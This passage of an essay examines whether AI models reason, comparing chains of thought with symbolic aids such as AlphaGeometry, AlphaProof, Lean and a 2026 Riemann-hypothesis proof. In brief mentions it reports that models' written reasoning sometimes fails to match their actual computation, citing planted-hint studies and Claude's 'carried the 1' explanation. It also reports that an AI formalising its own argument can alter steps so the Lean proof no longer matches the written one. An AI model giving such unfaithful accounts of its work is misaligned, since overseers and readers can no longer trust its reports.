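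Written steps can make up for a weaker network, within limits. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study from December 2025, a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly.

### A movable line

These measurements are hard to reconcile with Sutskever's comparison of one pass through a network to a fraction of a second of human thought, because no person can solve a 40-minute problem that fast. Deliberation may still be repeated intuition, but how much each repetition can do depends on the model, so a problem that takes one model many written steps may take another none.

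That favours people who see a difference of degree, at least on the number of steps. It does not settle the question under Evans and Stanovich's definition, because Subramani's questions require a model to chain true facts together but never to suppose something false. Asking a model for a one-word answer to a question like "What would follow if the ball cost 10 cents?" would test their definition better.

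Researchers who expect networks to learn deliberation can point to Hao and colleagues' vectors, which carried out several steps in a row without words. But this is a problem for Bengio's own definition of System 2 as thinking that people can put into words. *Beyond Semantics* and the planted hints raise the opposite problem, because there the words do not match the thinking. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) accepts that a chain of thought imitates human reasoning, but argues that it is still reasoning because it can produce new information. The paper compares the process to Kahneman's fast thinking, which is odd given how deliberate it looks.

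Supporters of symbols can still make the narrower claim that writing helps models reason. Opus 4.5 solved twice as many problems with writing as without, and the secret message shows that even Astra needs to write for some tasks. The text is a series of fixed, discrete symbols that the model can reread, which is useful for long serial work. But the text does not control the answer as a program does. Each line of a program uses only the values that earlier lines have passed to it, while a language model writing its last line can also draw on the original question, its training and a guess it made before it started writing.

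## What proof checkers and program code contribute

A language model can ignore what it wrote earlier in its chain of thought. In a formal proof, each line must follow from earlier ones, and a computer can check whether it does. Several of the best-known AI results in mathematics from 2026 come with a formal proof, and coding agents run the programs they write. So how much of the strongest AI reasoning happens in the network, and how much depends on the symbolic programs around it?

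What a symbolic program contributes depends on when it runs. During training, it can grade a network's attempts, as DeepSeek's programs did for R1-Zero, and the finished model then works without it. While a system is solving a problem, the program can reject a bad step so that the network tries another. After the work is done, the program can confirm that the result is right, but this adds no ideas to the result.

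Rejecting bad attempts during the search can greatly improve a network's results. Suppose a network has a 1 percent chance of finding a correct proof on each try. If it tries 300 times, the chance that at least one proof is correct is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, and a perfect checker will identify any correct proof. Without a checker, the network has 300 proofs, of which about three are correct on average, and no way to tell which.

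### AlphaGeometry

Belle and Marcus point to Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry as a system that thinks both fast and slow. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) described how it joins a language model to a symbolic engine with a list of geometrical rules. Their simplest example is to prove that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal.

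1. The engine applies its rules to the given facts, and then to the new facts, until nothing new comes out. If the conclusion is among the facts, the problem is solved.
2. If not, the language model reads the problem and suggests an extra point. Here it suggests D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with the extra point. AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. They are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.
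4. If the engine is still stuck, the model suggests another point, and so on until the time runs out.

The engine can list everything that follows from a fixed set of points. But one could add any of infinitely many points, and no rule picks out the useful one, so the network predicts which might help.

The engine also produced the training data, generating 100 million examples by drawing conclusions from random diagrams. About 9 million of them had proofs that needed a point the theorem did not mention, and the network learned from these what to add. The finished proofs need no separate check, because every step comes from one of the engine's rules.

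Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

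The engine solves 14 problems without a network, so it does more than check proofs. It solves 11 more with the trained network, or 4 more with the best human-written rules for choosing points.

Later the same year, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists and AlphaGeometry to Outperform Gold Medalists at IMO Geometry*, by Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, showed how much geometry a program can prove without the network. Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-tsun developed in the 1970s, gives every point coordinates and turns the problem into algebra. If the same triangle has B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (x, y), "AB equals AC" becomes 4x − 4 = 0, and "the angles are equal" becomes y(2 − 2x) = 0. The second expression is the first multiplied by −y/2, so whenever the first is zero, the second is too. This proves the theorem without anyone having to think of an extra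 point.

Trinh and colleagues credited Wu's method with 10 of the 30 problems, but when Sinha and colleagues reran it, it solved 15. Combined with older rule-based methods, it solved 21 on an ordinary laptop, with at most five minutes per problem. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two together solve 27.

A purely symbolic system therefore solved only four fewer problems than the most celebrated neurosymbolic one. The result is as much evidence about geometry as about how to design AI, because algebra can in principle settle almost any problem of this type, which is true of very few areas of mathematics.

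### AlphaProof

Most mathematics has no such engine, but it does have proof checkers. In the checker Lean, the bat-and-ball puzzle becomes the statement that for every number b, if b + (b + 1) = 1.1, then b = 0.05. Lean accepts a short proof of this. If you change 0.05 to 0.10, Lean rejects every attempted proof.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, uses Lean in all three ways. A network takes what remains to be proved and proposes a next line. Lean either rejects the line or returns what is still left to prove. A tree search like AlphaGo Zero's decides which lines to follow, and the completed proofs become training examples. This training requires an enormous number of problems, and few exist in Lean's language, so another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Bad translations did little harm, because a mistranslated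 problem is still a problem to prove, and Lean can still check the proof. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof first made up many variants and trained on those, sometimes for days.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

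Lean does less here than the engine does in AlphaGeometry. It has commands that finish routine algebra, and it reliably rejects invalid proofs, but the network has to find the argument.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later this help was no longer necessary, at least for Olympiad problems. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, just enough for gold. Both worked from the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, without a proof checker. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

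Neither company has fully described its training, so proof checkers may have helped train the models. But no symbolic program rejected any steps while the models worked. These results challenge the view, based on AlphaGeometry, that mathematical reasoning needs help from a symbolic program.

One explanation is that explicit symbolic reasoning only makes up for a model that is too simple. AlphaGeometry's network had about 151 million weights, tiny even in 2024, and could only suggest points, so it needed an engine to work out the consequences. A much richer model can work them out itself. If this explanation is right, better networks will remove the need for the symbolic reasoners that people add to today's networks.

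The argument applies well to the Olympiad, but that is a favourable case because its proofs take only a few pages. Small errors add up over longer proofs, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi, and a better model only increases the length at which they become a problem. An AI proof from November 2026 is far longer than that.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. If true, it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof found with Claude. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines.

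*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. To limit how many solutions an equation could have, Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

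Whole numbers have nothing that obviously corresponds to vanishing ten times. Alpöge had been working on two ideas that overcame this in a toy setting, and picked out the real setting that most resembled it. Claude then suggested a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift taking the place of one more repeat. Alpöge expected this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

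In a passage that Borretti (2026) reproduces in *Re*, Alpöge recalls planning since student days to take on this problem decades later, and trying to learn every tool that might be needed. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. The division of credit rests mostly on the account of Alpöge, whose employer sells Claude. Still, the account is specific, and it credits Claude with the kind of step that people usually call insight, which nobody could check when Claude proposed it.

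Lean's role in the earlier stages is less clear. Alpöge writes that "Claude and I have also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the ideas came first. But *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The Lean version has around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. If a model got each one right 99.999 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 3,600. An argument this long could hardly have been correct unless something caught the mistakes along the way, and Lean is the obvious candidate.

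### What the checkers established

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not a subtly different one? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every step?

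The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day.

- The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's.
- Several checkers written by different people in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

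Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent kernel checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks. This doesn't make the result less reliable, because the verdict comes from the kernels and anyone can repeat the run.

People know the theorem is true only because a symbolic program checked it. Neither the network nor its human partner could provide that certainty. An expert told Quanta that Alpöge's outline reads like the work of "an insane person", and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

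The proof checker and the code did not give an explanation. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, so 17 million lines of code do not qualify. They concede that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes and rely on what the reader already knows. Their definition captures what mathematicians want from a proof, but it has less bearing on whether Claude reasoned, because a line of thought can be sound before anyone else follows it.

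The proof has also become much easier to approach. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 the length of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it passed the same kinds of check. He is also writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November had 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen unproved statements.

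### OpenAI's 377 results

Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes reported that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results on 6 October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. He contrasted this with the months of expert guidance behind the Riemann proof, as Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A person can supply little of the reasoning in a single prompt, so the release is better evidence of what the system can do alone. However, a single prompt can start a long process in which the model calls on other programs.

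One of the strongest AI results of that autumn was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The weaker form states that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function stay a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. The paper presenting the proof lists OpenAI as its only author.

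Critics object to how OpenAI publishes. Since June, thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, under which credit and responsibility for a result should stay with people, but nobody in particular has taken responsibility for OpenAI's results. Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet tested many of the October results for a changed statement or a kernel bug. These complaints are about trust and manners and don't show that any result is wrong.

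A deeper criticism is that a Lean proof may not match the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two do not correspond. When an AI translates its own argument into Lean, it can repair or replace a step, and Lean checks only the final code. The theorem is then proved, but the check does not support the written argument.

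Even when a Lean proof is correct, the readable explanation next to it may not show how the model reasoned. It may be more like Claude's explanation that it had "carried the 1", which did not match how it had done the addition. Torres remarks that the Riemann proof avoids this problem because there is no written proof for the code to differ from.

Some AI-assisted proofs are much easier for people to follow than others. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three from November by how well people have digested them. A proof about the Euler equations of frictionless flow comes first, because its three authors wrote a readable paper and formalised the proof. A new Navier–Stokes proof comes second. It follows a strategy experts already expected, but its paper still needs work. The proof about the Generalized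 Riemann Hypothesis comes last.

### What counts as neurosymbolic

In April 2026, after the source code of Claude Code had leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the program is "plainly neurosymbolic" and a "massive vindication". His evidence is a part of the program called print.ts, which has 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nested if-then conditions. He says that Anthropic built it this way because a language model is too erratic to match patterns reliably, and that pioneers such as McCarthy and Minsky would have recognised the technique. He also counts AlphaFold, AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and ChatGPT's ability to run code as neurosymbolic successes, and concludes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling".

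One objection is that ordinary software around a network is much less than the built-in operations over variables that Marcus originally asked for. A few thousand lines of if-then statements control what happens to the network's output, but they don't give the network such operations. Every large program, including a web browser, has if-then statements. One reader commented under the post that companies had been wrapping simple string matching around GPT-3 almost from the start. The reader meant this as support for Marcus, but it also means that the wrapping can't explain why Claude Code is so much better than what came before.

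Marcus could make a better argument from how coding agents work. An agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. The computer that runs the program is a symbolic system, and its error messages guide the agent's search much as Lean's rejections guide AlphaProof's. The symbolic system thus contributes while the agent is solving the problem, and its contribution has little to do with print.ts.

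Whether it counts as neurosymbolic reasoning depends on whether attaching a Python interpreter is the same as attaching a SAT solver, a question Belle and Marcus leave open in a footnote. A SAT solver takes conditions on yes-or-no variables and looks for a combination that meets them all. Given "A or B", "not A, or C" and "not C", it returns that A and C are false and B is true. If you add "not B", it proves that no combination works. The solver makes these inferences itself, whereas a Python interpreter only carries out the steps in the program it is given.

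| Symbolic part | What it contributes | What the network still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine | Draws every conclusion from the known facts | Suggest extra points |
| SAT solver | Finds an answer or proves that there is none | State the conditions correctly |
| Lean | Accepts or rejects each step | Find the steps |
| Python interpreter | Carries out a procedure without slips | Devise the procedure |
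| Code such as print.ts | Handles what goes in and out | Everything above |

Marcus uses the word "neurosymbolic" for all five rows. The claim that reasoning needs symbols is strong and interesting for the first two, where the symbolic part does some of the reasoning, but has almost no content for the last. Belle and Marcus apply the word even more broadly when they describe AlphaFold, DeepMind's network for predicting protein shapes, as very much in the neurosymbolic spirit because its design includes geometrical constraints. By that standard, an image-recognition network with shared weights might qualify too.

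Researchers could test Marcus's claim about causes by running the same model with and without the surrounding program, or by putting a weaker model into the same program. The ARC-AGI-3 games come close to such a test, with mixed results. Writing each game's rules as a program helped GPT-5.6 Sol enormously, but newer models did as well without that method once they could keep their earlier reasoning.

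### Tasks that nobody can check

AI progress looks fastest in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check whether an answer is right. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

There are good reasons to expect such a gap. Training by reward needs a way to score attempts, and search needs a way to reject bad ones. Suppose the earlier network, which finds a correct proof once in 100 tries, had a checker that accepted 5 percent of wrong proofs. In 300 attempts, it would find about three correct proofs, but the checker would also accept about 15 wrong ones, so only one accepted proof in six would be correct. More attempts would not improve that ratio. For essays or research plans, a checker that was wrong only 5 percent of the time would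 be unusually accurate.

A checker does not have to be symbolic. AlphaGo Zero learned from who won its games, and human graders marked the Olympiad proofs of 2025. Language models can also check each other's prose. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. No proof checker was involved. The models need reliable feedback, and symbolic programs are the easiest source of it where they exist.

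In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. This is plausible for the parts of research that can be scored, but there is no score for judging what is worth working on.

This is also a problem for advocates of symbols, because the practical case for symbolic components is strongest where people can state the rules exactly, and networks already do very well there. Nobody knows how to write down the rules for open-ended tasks, such as choosing a question or telling an important finding from a trivial one.
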